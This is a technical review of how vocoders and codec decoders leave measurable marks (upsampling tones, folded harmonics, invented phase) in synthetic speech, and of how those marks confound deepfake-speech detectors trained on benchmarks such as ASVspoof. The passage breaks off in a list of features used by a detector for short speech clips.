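# Vocoders and speech synthesis architecture as confounds in detecting synthetic speech

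## How synthetic speech is made and how a vocoder can mislead a detector

Computers produce synthetic speech either from written text (text-to-speech) or by changing the voice in an existing recording (voice conversion). Its uses include film dubbing, devices for people with impaired speech, and fraud. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that Europol and Interpol have both identified synthetic speech as a critical threat.

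A detector, called a countermeasure in the speech-security literature, is a classifier that labels a recording real or synthetic. Detectors reach very low error rates on the standard benchmarks but often do much worse on recordings from elsewhere, as Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. One likely reason is the vocoder, the network that turns an intermediate description of speech into the final sound. Almost every synthetic voice passes through a vocoder, which leaves measurable marks. A detector may learn to recognize those marks and nothing else about how the speech was made.

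### From a sentence to a waveform

Many text-to-speech systems work in two stages. First, an acoustic model, such as Tacotron 2 or FastSpeech 2, takes the text, usually as phonemes (the sound units of the language), and predicts how long each sound lasts and how its energy is spread across frequencies. The usual format for these acoustic features is the mel spectrogram, a grid of energy by time and frequency, with frequency on a scale modelled on human hearing. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a waveform, the sequence of values that a loudspeaker plays.

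The acoustic model's spectrogram holds much less information than the waveform. HiFi-GAN (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) generates audio at 22,050 samples a second and receives one column of 80 energy values for every 256 samples. For a two-second sentence, the acoustic model supplies about 172 columns, or some 13,800 numbers, from which HiFi-GAN has to produce 44,100 samples. The spectrogram also omits phase, which is where each frequency component is in its cycle at a given moment, so the vocoder has to supply it from patterns learned in training.

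HiFi-GAN uses transposed convolutions (layers that lengthen a sequence) to stretch the mel spectrogram's columns step by step until there is one point per audio sample. After each step, parallel blocks add patterns of different lengths. This generator is trained against discriminators, networks that learn to distinguish its output from real recordings. Training also penalizes differences between the mel spectrograms of the output and the original recording. Only the discriminators constrain the details that a mel spectrogram leaves out.

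Listeners rated the quality of speech from the best version of the HiFi-GAN vocoder at 4.36 out of 5, close to the 4.45 they gave real recordings. For that test, Kong and colleagues computed mel spectrograms from real recordings, without using an acoustic model, and had the vocoder rebuild the sound. This produces resynthesised speech (also called copy-synthesis or vocoded speech), which is a real recording reduced to features or tokens and rebuilt with the same words and voice. In generated speech, the features come from a text-to-speech or voice-conversion model, and the supposed speaker may never have said those words.

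Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*, write the whole chain as

$$y = v(a(x))$$

where $x$ is the text, $a$ the acoustic model, $v$ the vocoder and $y$ the waveform. They then imagine a perfect acoustic model $a^*$ and a perfect vocoder $v^*$, whose output would be mathematically indistinguishable from human speech, and treat the gap between each actual component and its perfect counterpart as an error. With $h$ for the features that the vocoder receives, here $a(x)$, the two errors are

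$$\epsilon_a(x) = a(x) - a^*(x)$$

$$\epsilon_v(h) = v(h) - v^*(h)$$

An error can therefore enter in the features ($\epsilon_a$), such as an implausible rhythm or a spectrum that is too smooth, or in the conversion to sound ($\epsilon_v$). *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), which uses a separate small detector for each kind of flaw, links oversmoothed spectra to the acoustic models of older statistical synthesisers and tonal artefacts to neural vocoders. Resynthesised speech is made from the features $m$ of a real recording, so the output, $v(m) = v^*(m) + \epsilon_v(m)$, contains only the vocoder's error. Zhang and colleagues therefore use resynthesis to study vocoders alone.

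They also assume that the marks of the two components are independent, which is convenient but probably only roughly true. The vocoder's error depends on $a(x)$, so a vocoder trained only on features from real recordings may err differently on predicted ones. Developers treat this mismatch as a practical problem. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) inject noise while training one of their vocoders so that it copes better with imperfect features.

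### End-to-end models, voice conversion and codecs

Some systems nominally have no separate vocoder. VITS, presented in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021), converts text to a waveform in a single model whose parts are trained together. It replaces the mel spectrogram with latent variables, an internal code that the model learns. Yet the paper describes the model's last part as "essentially the HiFi-GAN V1 generator". A system's output may therefore carry a vocoder's marks even if the system is called end-to-end.

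Voice conversion starts from a recording instead of text. *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion* (Dhar, Jana and Das, 2025) divides it into analysis, which extracts features from the source speaker's recording; mapping, which changes those features to resemble the target speaker's; and reconstruction, in which a vocoder turns the changed features into sound. In the notation above, $x$ becomes the source recording and $a$ covers both analysis and mapping. A real person spoke the words, but the output still counts as generated speech because its features do not come from a recording of the target speaker saying them.

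A third method uses a neural codec, a learned encoder and decoder that compress audio to tokens and rebuild it. VALL-E, the text-to-speech system that Wang, Chen and colleagues presented in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), uses a codec called EnCodec. The encoder divides each second of audio into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 entries. The first code gives a coarse approximation, and each later code describes the remaining error. Ten seconds of speech becomes a table of 750 by 8 codes. VALL-E's language model predicts this table from phonemes and a three-second sample of the target voice, and EnCodec's decoder turns the table into sound. The language model corresponds to $a$ and the codec decoder to $v$. But engineers designed codecs to compress ordinary audio, so real recordings can pass through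 the same decoder.

Speech synthesis has advanced quickly since then, though mostly in the stages before the vocoder. Xiang and colleagues sort current systems into four overlapping designs: language models that predict discrete tokens, models that generate continuous features in parallel, hybrids of those two, and models that predict continuous features patch by patch. All four still need a final network that outputs audio samples. In their own system, which led the Artificial Analysis text-to-speech leaderboard in July 2026, a language model plans the speech, a flow-matching model (one that refines noise into features over several steps) produces a mel spectrogram, and a version of BigVGAN turns the spectrogram into audio. Lee, Ping and colleagues built that vocoder (*BigVGAN*, 2022) by modifying the HiFi-GAN generator and enlarging it to as many as 112 million parameters, so that it would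 work without retuning on speakers, languages and recording conditions absent from its training data.

The final steps of synthesis can also differ within a single product family. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes one variant that goes through a mel spectrogram and a modified BigVGAN, and another that sends 16 layers of codec tokens directly to a lightweight convolutional decoder. Two clips from the same text-to-speech family may therefore carry different vocoder traces, which are any measurable marks that a vocoder or codec decoder leaves in its output. Systems that otherwise have little in common may also share a vocoder.

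### Training and scoring a detector

Researchers train a detector by collecting clips labeled real or synthetic and adjusting a network's weights until its scores separate the two. The procedure does not specify which property of the sound the network should use, so it can use any difference that lowers the training error.

The usual summary of performance is the equal error rate (EER). Say a detector scores ten real and ten synthetic clips between 0 and 1, with high scores meaning "real". Three of the real clips get 0.58, 0.41 and 0.30, and the other seven score above 0.65. Three of the synthetic clips get 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, and the other seven score below 0.30. The errors then depend on where one puts the threshold:

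| Threshold | Real clips below it (false alarms) | Synthetic clips above it (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.50, where both are 20%, so the EER is 20%. A detector that guesses has an EER of 50%, and a perfect one has an EER of 0%. The EER is simple and easy to compare across papers, but calculating it involves choosing a new threshold for each test set using the correct labels. A detector in use has to keep a threshold set in advance. For that reason, Rubio and colleagues fix a threshold on clean audio before they alter the test clips, and report a measure that weights the two kinds of error.

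A few detectors are common in this literature. RawNet2, which Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) first applied to synthetic speech detection in *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2*, passes the raw waveform through a bank of band-pass filters and then a neural network. *AASIST* (2021) introduced a detector of the same name that combines evidence across frequency and time using graph attention, a way of weighing relations between parts of the signal. Its light version has only 85,000 parameters. Most current detectors start with a self-supervised encoder, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. The most common, XLS-R, was trained on speech in 128 languages to distinguish the true content of masked stretches from decoys. A smaller classifier, often AASIST, then uses the encoder's features to classify the speech. Cuccovillo and colleagues regard such detectors as the state of the art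 and attribute their better performance on unfamiliar data to the encoder.

Studies also tend to reuse the same test sets. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges that began in 2015 with voice-conversion and text-to-speech attacks on speaker verification, as *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) recounts. The synthetic-speech part of the 2019 edition, called "logical access", has six synthesis systems in its training data and thirteen unseen ones in its evaluation data. The 2021 edition sends speech from the same systems over telephone and internet-call codecs. The newest edition, which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) describe in *ASVspoof 5*, uses crowdsourced recordings from far more speakers and adds adversarial attacks, which are clips altered to defeat detectors. Its evaluation data contain sixteen kinds of attack, and the organisers passed both real and synthetic clips through various codecs,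 according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). In-the-Wild, from *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), contains 17.2 hours of fakes and 20.7 hours of authentic speech from 58 politicians and celebrities. Researchers commonly train detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and test them on In-the-Wild to see how well they work outside the laboratory.

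### When "synthetic" and "vocoded" are the same label

A confound is a property that varies with the label in a dataset, so that nobody can tell its effect from that of the property of interest. A shortcut is a confounded cue that a particular trained classifier relies on.

Rubio and colleagues define a confounded shortcut formally. Let $S$ be the label, $Z$ the marks inherent in synthesis, $C$ some other property of the clips, and $\hat{Z}$ the detector's internal representation. The detector has a confounded shortcut on $C$ if $C$ and $S$ are statistically dependent in the training data and $\hat{Z}$ still depends on $C$ once $Z$ is known. One can check the first condition by measuring the clips, and the second by altering $C$ in the test clips and observing how the scores change. A drop in performance on new data is not enough to show a shortcut, since a noisy line degrades almost any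 detector, including one that learned $Z$.

Now take a typical training set and sort its clips by where their features came from and whether they passed through a vocoder:

| | No vocoder | Vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Features from a real recording** | Ordinary recordings, label "real" | Resynthesised speech, usually absent |
| **Features from a model** | Practically empty | Generated speech, label "synthetic" |

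The data fill only two of the four possible combinations: natural speech that has not been vocoded and synthetic speech that has. Unit selection, an older technique that splices recorded fragments together, is a partial exception. A classifier that detected only vocoding would achieve an equal error rate (EER) of 0% here, as would one that detected only generated features. More data from the same two combinations would not distinguish these classifiers.

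A detector trained on such data could be using any mixture of three things: oddities of the generated speech itself ($\epsilon_a$), such as unnatural intonation; the vocoder trace ($\epsilon_v$); and accidents of data collection, such as synthetic clips having shorter silences at the start or a different loudness. Cuccovillo and colleagues think detectors usually rely most on the vocoder trace, because it is often more conspicuous than the flaws of synthesis. They also point out that detectors depend heavily on silent intervals, background noise and frequency bands with little speech, where the content of the speech can hardly matter. Rubio and colleagues also find a strong dependence on silence but class it as an accident of how the clips were prepared. Both readings can be correct, because a detector could use the length of a silence, which depends on how the clip was prepared, as well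 as its texture, which the vocoder produced.

The two groups disagree about whether a detector should rely on the vocoder trace. Rubio and colleagues count vocoder phase anomalies among the intrinsic marks of synthesis, features "that models should ideally learn". Cuccovillo and colleagues consider the trace a shortcut, because it appears whenever a neural network turns acoustic features into a waveform, "even when they originate from pristine natural recordings". They argue that a proper detector should classify a resynthesised recording as natural.

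Which of them is right depends on how often real speech carries the trace in the setting where the detector will be used. If a bank's customers all call over conventional telephone lines, no genuine call has passed through a neural codec, so the trace is good evidence of a fake, regardless of why the detector learned it. If 5% of genuine calls then start to arrive through an app that compresses speech with a neural codec, a detector that relies only on the trace would flag all of them, producing 50 false alarms per 1,000 genuine calls. Its EER on a test set without such calls would not reflect these errors. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that training on codec-rebuilt speech does lead detectors to associate codec artefacts with the "fake" label.

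A detector that has learned the trace of HiFi-GAN specifically may also miss a fraudster who uses a different vocoder. For a researcher who wants to know whether a detector recognises anything about generated speech beyond its last processing step, the trace is a confound even at the bank with the old telephone lines.

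## How vocoders leave marks in the waveform

Many of the marks in a vocoder's output come from how it expands a few columns of features into thousands of audio samples. Some are tones at fixed frequencies, which anyone can calculate from the network's layout alone. Others move with the pitch of the voice or are small errors in how the frequency components line up in time.

A signal's spectrum shows how much of each frequency the signal contains. Audio with $F$ samples a second can only represent frequencies up to $F/2$, the Nyquist limit. A component at 0 Hz is a constant offset, so the signal's average is not zero. Listeners can't hear this offset in a recording, but an offset inside a vocoder can turn into a tone.

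### Upsampling and fixed tones

HiFi-GAN lengthens its feature sequence with layers called transposed convolutions. A transposed convolution with a stride of 8 produces eight output values for every input value. This is equivalent to inserting seven zeros after each input value, then sliding a short list of learned weights, called the kernel, along the longer sequence and taking a weighted sum at each position.

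The zeros have an odd effect on the spectrum. Let $x[m]$ be the input, at a rate of $f_{in}$ values a second, and let $v[n]$ be the stretched sequence, at the rate $f_{out} = s f_{in}$ for a stride of $s$. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sum that defines the spectrum, so

$$V(f) = \sum_n v[n]\, e^{-2\pi i f n / f_{out}} = \sum_m x[m]\, e^{-2\pi i f m / f_{in}} = X(f)$$

The spectrum $X(f)$ of a sampled signal repeats every $f_{in}$. At the old rate, the repeats lay above the Nyquist limit and had no effect. The new limit is $s$ times higher, so the signal now includes the repeats as copies of the original spectrum, some of them mirrored.

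*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal et al., 2025) uses this argument to explain the regular peaks in generated music. If the input has an offset, its spectrum has a peak at 0 Hz, and the copies put further peaks at $f_{in}$, $2f_{in}$ and so on up to the new limit. A stride of $k$ gives $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1$ peaks, including the one at 0 Hz, so a stride of 8 gives five.

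The kernel can weaken these copies or even cancel them. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, show when it does. Suppose that the input is constant, with the value $\mu$. Each output value then depends on only some of the kernel's weights $h$, namely every $s$-th one:

$$y[sm + r] = \mu\, G_r, \qquad G_r = \sum_q h[r + qs], \qquad 0 \le r < s$$

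If the sums $G_r$ are all equal, the output is constant too. Otherwise, it repeats every $s$ samples, which produces a tone.

With a stride of 2 and the kernel (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the two sets of alternate weights sum to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A constant input of 1 therefore produces 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and so on, which is an offset of 0.7 plus a tone of amplitude 0.1. If the last weight were 0.1, both sums would be 0.6 and there would be no tone.

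The two explanations are the same fact seen in frequency and in time. The kernel multiplies the copy at $k f_{in}$ by

$$H(k f_{in}) = \sum_{r=0}^{s-1} G_r\, e^{-2\pi i k r / s}$$

This is zero for every $k$ from 1 to $s-1$ only if all the sums are equal, and training doesn't force them to be. Afchar and colleagues also argue that a kernel with few weights is unlikely to cancel all the copies, although a constant kernel exactly as long as the stride would.

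Offsets are common inside vocoders because most layers add a learned constant, called a bias, and the activation functions between layers tend to push the average away from zero.

Now take a whole vocoder with strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2 and an output rate of 22,050 Hz. The best version of HiFi-GAN has this layout, and so does the decoder of OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system that Liu and Liu examine. Dividing the output rate by the strides that remain gives each layer's input rate, and the rule above gives the peaks that an offset at its input can produce:

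| Layer | Stride | Input rate (Hz) | Output rate (Hz) | Possible peaks above 0 Hz (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 86.1 | 689.1 | 86.1, 172.3, 258.4, 344.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 689.1 | 5,512.5 | 689.1, 1,378.1, 2,067.2, 2,756.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,512.5 | 11,025 | 5,512.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 11,025 | 22,050 | 11,025 |

Each layer also adds copies of everything in its input, including the tones that earlier layers made. Layer 2 copies the 86.1 Hz tone from layer 1 to 602.9 and 775.2 Hz, on either side of 689.1 Hz. Layer 3 mirrors the 689.1 Hz tone to 4,823.4 Hz. After the last layer, there may be a peak at any multiple of 86.1 Hz up to 11,025 Hz, which makes $\lfloor 256/2 \rfloor + 1 = 129$ possible peaks. For the codec EnCodec, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, the same formula gives 161. Afchar and colleagues averaged the spectra at each layer of EnCodec's decoder and found peaks at the frequencies predicted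 from the strides.

Most of the 129 peaks won't be visible in a recording of speech. Their heights depend on the offsets, the learned kernels and how hundreds of channels add up, so Liu and Liu treat the predicted frequencies only as places to look. At low frequencies, the harmonics of the voice easily cover the peaks. Many detectors also use audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, which removes everything above 8,000 Hz, including the tone at 11,025 Hz. So of the direct peaks in the table, the one at 5,512.5 Hz is probably the easiest to find.

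### What training and other upsampling layers change

Training could in principle remove the tones by adjusting the weights. *Upsampling Artifacts in Neural Audio Synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) examines networks before and after training. An untrained MelGAN, an older vocoder with the same strides, already produced steady tones when fed white noise, and so did Demucs, a network that separates the instruments in a song. Removing all the biases and the first-layer activations from Demucs made the tones much weaker, which supports the idea that offsets are the main source.

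MelGAN and HiFi-GAN avoid one cause of tones. Their kernels have 16, 16, 4 and 4 weights, twice the stride in every layer, so each output value is a sum over the same number of weights. With a kernel of length 3 and a stride of 2, output values would alternate between using one weight and two, which would produce a tone even if all the weights were equal. Using a kernel twice as long as the stride prevents that, but Pons and colleagues point out that unequal weights still produce a tone.

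They then trained versions of a Demucs-like network, each with about 700 million parameters, using different upsampling layers. The version with transposed convolutions separated the instruments with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 5.35 dB, against 5.17 dB for nearest-neighbour interpolation (repeating each value) and 4.62 dB for linear interpolation. So training can largely compensate for artifacts present before training. But in informal listening, the researchers still heard tones after training, especially in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data. This may partly explain why silence is so useful to synthetic speech detectors, since no voice covers a weak tone.

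The adversarial part of training may add to the problem. HiFi-GAN's discriminators contain strided convolutions, so the signal they send back to the generator passes through the transposed version of those layers. Pons and colleagues warn that this signal can therefore contain its own regular high-frequency patterns, though they consider this effect understudied in audio.

Interpolation avoids the tones that an offset would cause, because interpolating between equal values gives the same value back. This contradicts Afchar and colleagues' argument that their result also covers linear interpolation because one can fold the interpolation filter into the learned kernel. Pons and colleagues found no tones after nearest-neighbour or linear interpolation, but they did find a loss of energy at high frequencies, which later layers have to correct. Subpixel convolution, which computes the new values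 with separate filters and interleaves them, has no such loss but can produce the same tones as a transposed convolution.

Interpolation also leaves some mirrored copies of the signal. In *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) passed synthetic notes through different upsampling layers and measured the energy of the spurious components relative to the true harmonics. It was −21.7 dB for a randomly initialised transposed convolution, −25.9 dB for nearest-neighbour interpolation and −48.1 dB for linear interpolation, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy. Nearest-neighbour interpolation thus removes the fixed tones but leaves most of the mirrored copies.

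A vocoder's name is not enough to tell which of these layers it contains. *The HCCL-DKU system for fake audio generation task* (2022), an entry to a challenge in making fake speech, describes a decoder that is essentially HiFi-GAN's generator, but with each transposed convolution replaced by nearest-neighbour interpolation and an ordinary convolution. The stated reason for the change was to avoid these artefacts.

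### Activation functions and folded harmonics

Without activation functions, a stack of convolutions could only filter its input. HiFi-GAN uses the leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and shrinks negative ones. The plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, is easier to analyse. Gu and colleagues write out what it does to a sine wave, whose angle $\theta$ grows steadily with time:

$$\max(0, \sin\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\sin\theta - \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos 2\theta}{3} + \frac{\cos 4\theta}{15} + \frac{\cos 6\theta}{35} + \dots\right)$$

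The result contains the original frequency at half strength, harmonics at every even multiple of that frequency, and a constant offset of $1/\pi$. The next transposed convolution turns that offset into a fixed tone. A leaky ReLU with slope $a$ for negative values equals $ax + (1-a)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so it creates the same offset and harmonics, slightly weaker.

An endless series of harmonics can't fit below the Nyquist limit. After the third layer in the example above, the features have 11,025 values a second, so the limit is 5,512.5 Hz. Suppose one channel contains a 2,000 Hz sine wave. The harmonic at 4,000 Hz fits, but the one at 8,000 Hz is above the limit. At this sampling rate, an 8,000 Hz wave has the same sampled values as a wave at 11,025 − 8,000 = 3,025 Hz, so the harmonic appears at 3,025 Hz. This folding, called aliasing, also moves the harmonic at 12,000 Hz to 975 Hz and the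 one at 16,000 Hz to 4,975 Hz.

The folded harmonics weaken quickly. The one at 3,025 Hz has an amplitude of $2/(15\pi) \approx 0.042$, about 8% of the surviving sine wave, and the one at 975 Hz has less than 4%. But a voice with harmonics at multiples of 2,000 Hz would not produce these frequencies. A vocoder also applies dozens of activations in sequence, so the errors can build up.

Folded harmonics move when the pitch changes, while the fixed tones stay in place. If the sine wave rises from 2,000 to 2,100 Hz, its fourth harmonic rises from 8,000 to 8,400 Hz, and the folded version falls from 3,025 to 2,625 Hz. Averaging the spectrum over a long clip therefore brings out the fixed tones but smears the folded harmonics, so a detector that looks for aliasing has to examine short stretches of speech.

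BigVGAN reduces this folding. Lee and colleagues replaced the leaky ReLU with a function called Snake:

$$f_\alpha(x) = x + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sin^2(\alpha x)$$

The network learns $\alpha$ separately for each channel. The sine term makes it easier to produce periodic sounds, but it also creates new high frequencies. BigVGAN therefore doubles the sampling rate before each Snake activation, then filters out frequencies too high for the original rate and halves the rate again. Only harmonics above the Nyquist limit of the doubled rate still fold back.

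In the tests with synthetic notes, spurious energy averaged −25.3 dB for the leaky ReLU, −39.6 dB for a close variant of Snake, and −41.3 dB for that variant with the rate doubled. Most of the reduction came from the smoother function, and the extra filtering lowered the energy by less than 2 dB more. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that the filter helped. When listeners compared resynthesised music with the originals, the small BigVGAN scored 4.20 out of 5 for similarity, 4.15 without the filter, and 4.12 without the filter or Snake.

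### Decoders that predict a spectrum

Some decoders stop upsampling before they reach the audio sample rate. They predict a small spectrum for each short frame, and an inverse short-time Fourier transform then turns each spectrum into a snippet of sound and adds the overlapping snippets together.

The text-to-speech system CosyVoice2 does this with very short frames. Its audio has 24,000 samples a second, each frame covers 16 samples, and a new frame starts every 4 samples (the hop). To predict the marks, Liu and Liu split each spectral coefficient into its average over time and the remainder. The average adds the same snippet every 4 samples, so the sum of these snippets also repeats every 4 samples and can contain only frequencies that are multiples of 24,000 / 4 = 6,000 Hz.

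The remainder can carry tones from earlier layers. In CosyVoice2, the last upsampling layer produces 6,000 values a second, and Liu and Liu found a tone at 2,000 Hz in its output. The inverse transform can copy such a tone to either side of each multiple of 6,000 Hz, for example to 2 × 6,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu tested this prediction on 200 CosyVoice2 recordings, measuring each spectrum in steps of 0.1 Hz, and found narrow peaks at 6,000 and 10,000 Hz. The same reasoning also allows peaks at 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, so here too the theory limits where peaks can appear but doesn't determine how strong each one will be.

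*Vocos* (Siuzdak, 2023) went further and removed the learned upsampling altogether. Its vocoder keeps one set of features per frame through all its layers, predicts a full spectrum of magnitudes and phases, and uses only the inverse transform to reach the audio rate. It has no transposed convolutions, so it doesn't produce the tones they cause. The argument about averages still applies in principle. With a hop of 256 samples at 24,000 Hz, any constant part of the coefficients would produce tones at multiples of 93.75 Hz. In speech, though, the phases keep changing from frame to frame, so the average of each coefficient may be close to zero.

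### Phase and other missing detail

HiFi-GAN's input is a mel spectrogram, and each column represents 1,024 samples of audio. A Fourier transform of those samples gives a magnitude and a phase at each of 513 frequencies. The mel spectrogram replaces these 1,026 numbers with 80, none of which describes phase. Many mel spectrograms also stop at 8,000 Hz, so a vocoder that works at 22,050 Hz has to generate both the magnitudes and the phases between 8,000 and 11,025 Hz without input for that range.

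Training also does little to push a vocoder towards the original phase. In HiFi-GAN's loss, Kong and colleagues give the difference between mel spectrograms a weight of 45, against 1 for each discriminator's score and 2 for a comparison of the discriminators' internal features. The mel spectrogram term, despite being the heaviest, hardly constrains phase. HiFi-GAN also has no random input, so it always turns the same spectrogram into the same waveform, while real speech with that spectrogram could have had many different phases. A detector might pick up this regularity, although we can't calculate its form in advance as we can for the fixed tones.

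Predicting phase explicitly, as Vocos does, is hard because phase is an angle. Values just below $\pi$ and just above $-\pi$ are nearly the same angle, although the numbers are far apart. Vocos therefore outputs the cosine and sine of a predicted value, which always gives a valid angle. When Siuzdak had the network predict the angle directly, a standard speech quality score fell from 3.70 to 3.57.

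*Revisiting Vocos*, by Gaznepoğlu, Zalkow and colleagues, tested magnitude and phase prediction separately. A version of Vocos that received the true phases and predicted only magnitudes came very close to the original audio. A version that received the true magnitudes and predicted only phases did worse than the ordinary Vocos, which predicts both. Vocos probably compensates for some of its phase errors by changing the magnitudes. Its output may therefore differ from real speech in the magnitudes as well, even though the network can model them well.

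The two papers differ on how well Vocos performs. Siuzdak found an error in periodicity (how regularly the waveform repeats in voiced sounds) of 0.101 for Vocos and 0.108 for BigVGAN, and listening tests showed no significant difference. Gaznepoğlu and colleagues trained Vocos and the newer BigVGANv2 with the same recipe and measured errors of 0.126 and 0.071, and their listeners clearly preferred BigVGANv2. Their input stopped at 8,000 Hz, while Siuzdak's had 100 bands instead of 80, so Vocos may perform worse when it has to generate high frequencies that are missing from its input.

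Gaznepoğlu and colleagues also found that the standard Vocos code caps every magnitude at 100, which may distort the strongest components of loud speech. Up to 41% of the training clips exceeded that cap when scaled to nearly full volume. They raised the cap to 400.

### What to expect from four vocoders

| Vocoder | Upsampling | Activation | Marks it should reduce | Marks it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
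| HiFi-GAN | Transposed convolution | Leaky ReLU, no filtering | Tones from uneven kernel overlap | Other fixed tones, mirrored copies, folded harmonics, invented phase |
| BigVGAN | Transposed convolution | Snake at double rate, filtered | Folded harmonics | Fixed tones, mirrored copies, invented phase |
| Vocos | Inverse Fourier transform only | No activations at audio rate | Transposed-convolution tones, copies and folding | Phase errors, perhaps weak tones at the frame rate |
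| Pupu-Vocoder | Zero insertion and a fixed low-pass filter | Snake variant with stronger anti-aliasing | Fixed tones, mirrored copies, folded harmonics | Invented phase, distorted harmonics |

BigVGAN's filtering does not prevent the fixed tones. The $\sin^2$ term in Snake is never negative, so it adds an offset, which passes through a low-pass filter. The transposed convolutions that follow can turn this offset into a tone, just as in HiFi-GAN. The large BigVGAN has strides of 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and at 24,000 Hz its layers can directly produce peaks at 93.75, 187.5, 375, 750, 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 Hz. HiFi-GAN's strides at the same rate give all of these, plus 281.25 and 2,250 Hz. A detector that had learned the positions of HiFi-GAN's peaks could therefore find BigVGAN's peaks at some of the same frequencies.

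Lee and colleagues tried to replace the transposed convolutions, but training became unstable and collapsed early with anti-aliased upsampling, and also collapsed with nearest-neighbour interpolation. They present these results as preliminary and perhaps specific to BigVGAN.

Gu and colleagues later got such a design to work in Pupu-Vocoder. After inserting zeros, a fixed filter removes the copies, which leaves the upper part of the spectrum empty. Pupu-Vocoder then fills the empty part with a noise-like signal, which it derives from its own early features. This seems to be what makes training work, since listeners rated the small model 1.49 points worse, on a scale from −3 to 3, when the researchers removed the fill. For the activations, Pupu-Vocoder doubles the rate, as BigVGAN does, and also averages the function over the straight line between neighbouring samples:

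$$y_t = \int_0^1 f\big(x_{t-1} + u\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)\, du$$

where $f$ is the activation function and $u$ runs from one sample to the next. The averaging softens sudden changes that would otherwise create high frequencies. In the tests with synthetic notes, spurious energy fell to −46.0 dB for the activation and −53.9 dB for the upsampling layer.

Those figures are for separate modules, and a trained vocoder may behave differently. Because the noise-like fill comes from zero insertion, it could bring back some regular structure. Removing aliasing also doesn't remove every trace of a vocoder. In a spectrogram of a singing voice, Pupu-Vocoder's high harmonics had distorted shapes, which Gu and colleagues think may come from its lack of phase modelling.

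The listening tests also suggest that developers have little reason to remove the fixed tones. Putting transposed convolutions back into the small Pupu-Vocoder lowered its rating on singing by only 0.15 points, while going back to the leaky ReLU lowered it by 1.45. Clean synthesis is also slow. Without a graphics card, the large Pupu-Vocoder needed 18.8 seconds to produce one second of audio, compared with 4.2 for the large BigVGAN, 0.4 for HiFi-GAN and 0.02 for Vocos. Commercial systems that have to respond quickly will probably keep using designs that leave marks.

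### How far these marks support detection

To find fixed tones, researchers average the spectrum over a whole clip, which blurs the changing content into a smooth curve. They then subtract a baseline drawn through the curve's low points and keep the narrow peaks that remain. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for generated music, adds a second Fourier transform, applied to the magnitude spectrum, which turns regularly spaced peaks into a few clean spikes.

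*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* imitates the tones by training one component of its detector on recordings with one or two artificial resonances between 1 and 8 kHz. The imitation is rough. At the sharpness used, a resonance at 5,000 Hz is between about 60 and 170 Hz wide, while a true upsampling tone is less than 1 Hz wide in a clip of several seconds.

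The best test of the peaks alone comes from music. Afchar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, only on the peaks left after subtracting the baseline. The synthetic class contained the same pieces as the real class, rebuilt by an autoencoder, so the classifier could not use differences in content. It correctly classified 99.87% of the originals, 99.81% of the pieces rebuilt by the codec EnCodec, and 99.68% of those rebuilt by another codec, DAC. They also trained DAC several times, with different data or different random starting weights, and the peaks stayed in the same places.

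The classifier did much worse when the generator changed in an unknown way. After training on recent versions of the music generators Suno and Udio, it detected all or nearly all clips from two older Suno versions but only 39.83% from another version of Udio. A much larger neural network, tested with different real music, detected 96% of those Udio clips, so the clips must contain cues the classifier missed. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio had changed its architecture.

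Changing the playback speed also moves the peaks. Playing a clip 5% faster shifts a tone from 5,512.5 to 5,788 Hz, where a detector that expects fixed positions will miss it. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, avoid this by using a logarithmic frequency scale, on which a speed change shifts every peak by the same distance. Their detector slides a learned pattern along the scale to find the best match, and can estimate the speed change.

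Speech is harder, because clips are short and there is less to average. Liu and Liu built a detector for four-second clips that combines four kinds of measurements:

- peaks above the baseline anywhere between 1 and 7.95 kHz;
- the height of the spectrum at 23 frequencies that they calculated from the layouts of common vocoders and codecs;
- statistics on the general shape of the spectrum over short windows;
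- how quickly that shape changes over time.

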